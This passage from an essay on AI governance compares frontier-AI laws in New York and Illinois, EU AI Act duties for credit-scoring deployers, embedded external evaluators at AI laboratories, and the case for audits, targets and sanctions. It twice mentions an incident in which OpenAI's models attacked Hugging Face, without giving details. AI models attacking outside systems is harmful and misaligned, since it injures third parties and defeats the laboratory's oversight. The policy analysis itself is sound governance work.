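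| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two | Every year from 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1m for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies it covers. Several laboratories earn many times more, so the fine alone will do little to deter them. A public finding that a laboratory broke its own safety rules might do it more harm.

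These laws turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but each laboratory still writes its own framework and can promise less, as OpenAI may have done in its second framework.

Illinois's law could help, because an auditor can find departures from a laboratory's own framework that the laboratory would not report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits. Much depends on the standard the auditors apply. If they check only whether a laboratory follows its framework, they will not catch one that is too lax. American accountants already knew how to audit accounts when Sarbanes–Oxley passed, and they had an agreed standard for testing controls within two years. Nobody has comparable experience of auditing a laboratory's defences against catastrophic misuse.

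Deadlines for reporting incidents have a weakness too, because a company can report only incidents it has noticed. A 72-hour deadline would not have helped OpenAI discover its models' attack on Hugging Face any sooner.

### The EU's duties on companies that use AI

The EU AI Act goes further than any governance code in what it asks of deployers. It classes AI systems that judge whether people are creditworthy as high-risk. A company that uses such a system must:

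- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- give the job of overseeing it to people with the right competence, training and authority
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them
- assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it
- explain the system's role in a decision, if an applicant whom it seriously affects asks

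A deployer that breaches its main duties can be fined up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties would give refused applicants some of the information that annual reports leave out. A lender that trained its own model would also have the heavier duties of a provider, including testing the model's accuracy and keeping technical documents that regulators can inspect.

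Model drift may still go undetected under the Act. A bank can satisfy the monitoring duty by following existing financial services rules on internal governance, which do not set an error rate for refusals. The rights assessment happens before first use, when the model has not yet had time to drift.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to rely on were late. A company cannot easily prepare for a binding rule when its date and detailed meaning are unsettled.

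### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

In autumn 2026 two laboratories gave outsiders access, though no law required it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of employees. The company likened them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

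OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This is the most promising check on a laboratory so far, because the evaluators can see what staff do, not only what the company writes. They might have seen the warning signs that OpenAI's staff underestimated before the Hugging Face attack. They could also tell a board things that managers had missed or preferred not to mention.

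Unlike bank examiners, who can stay whether the bank likes them or not and whose agency can order changes, METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them, and they cannot stop a release. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks it to be. Six people also cannot follow everything at a company that trains frontier models, so evaluators have to choose where to look. Because the arrangements are only weeks old, there is no record yet of a report that embarrassed the host.

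### The case against binding rules

Cost is the most common objection, and it is a good one for small companies. The American figures show why requiring an AI audit of every deployer would be a mistake, since a shop with a customer service chatbot does not need one. The objection is much weaker for the laboratories. An extra $219,000 would be less than 0.05% of the revenue of a company that just meets New York's $500m threshold, so such a company could afford an AI safety audit that cost many times more.

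Companies also comply superficially with laws and targets. Two-thirds of the American companies that later corrected their accounts had received a clean opinion on their controls, and the FTSE 350 met its target for women largely through part-time directors. Legal duties can also make companies more guarded, because a frank statement may become evidence against them. Codes at least let a company admit a departure with few consequences, though the British and Italian evidence suggests that many companies do not do so.

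Precise rules for AI can also go out of date within a year or two. California's law defines a frontier model partly by whether its training used more than 10^26 operations. As training becomes more efficient, a developer can build an equally dangerous model below that threshold. A code can use broader terms and be revised without a legislature, but broad terms are also what make codes hard to enforce. It might be better to set the duty in law, such as a yearly audit, and let an expert body update the tests. The American auditing standard worked this way, and the body that wrote it cut the excess in three years without a new act of Congress.

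### Which features make the difference

The evidence is strongest for measurable targets that outsiders can check. They worked with a legal penalty in Norway and without one in Britain, and the same pattern appeared in British directors' pensions. Their weakness is that companies improve the number and little else, so the choice of number matters. For the lender, a useful one would be the share of refused applicants whom an independent recheck finds creditworthy. If the lender chose which refusals to recheck, it could select cases that make the figure look good.

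Sanctions speed up change and reach companies that would otherwise not comply, as Norway's did after the voluntary period failed. They also give companies a reason to avoid the rule, and half the Norwegian companies did so by changing their legal form. A laboratory could not avoid a United States law so easily if the law applied to any laboratory with customers there, because it would have to give up a large market.

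Audits have had real but modest benefits. The gains at small American companies seem to have exceeded the fees in one study but disappeared in another, and auditors caught about a third of the problems in time. Audits are most useful when a question can't be settled by counting something and the company itself may not know the answer, which is more true of AI laboratories than of most deployers.

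The evidence for naming a responsible person comes mainly from opinion surveys and a few enforcement cases. Still, naming someone costs less than an audit and removes the excuse that everyone thought someone else was checking. King V and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for clear responsibility, but neither lets a regulator fine the responsible person, whereas regulators of British banks can.
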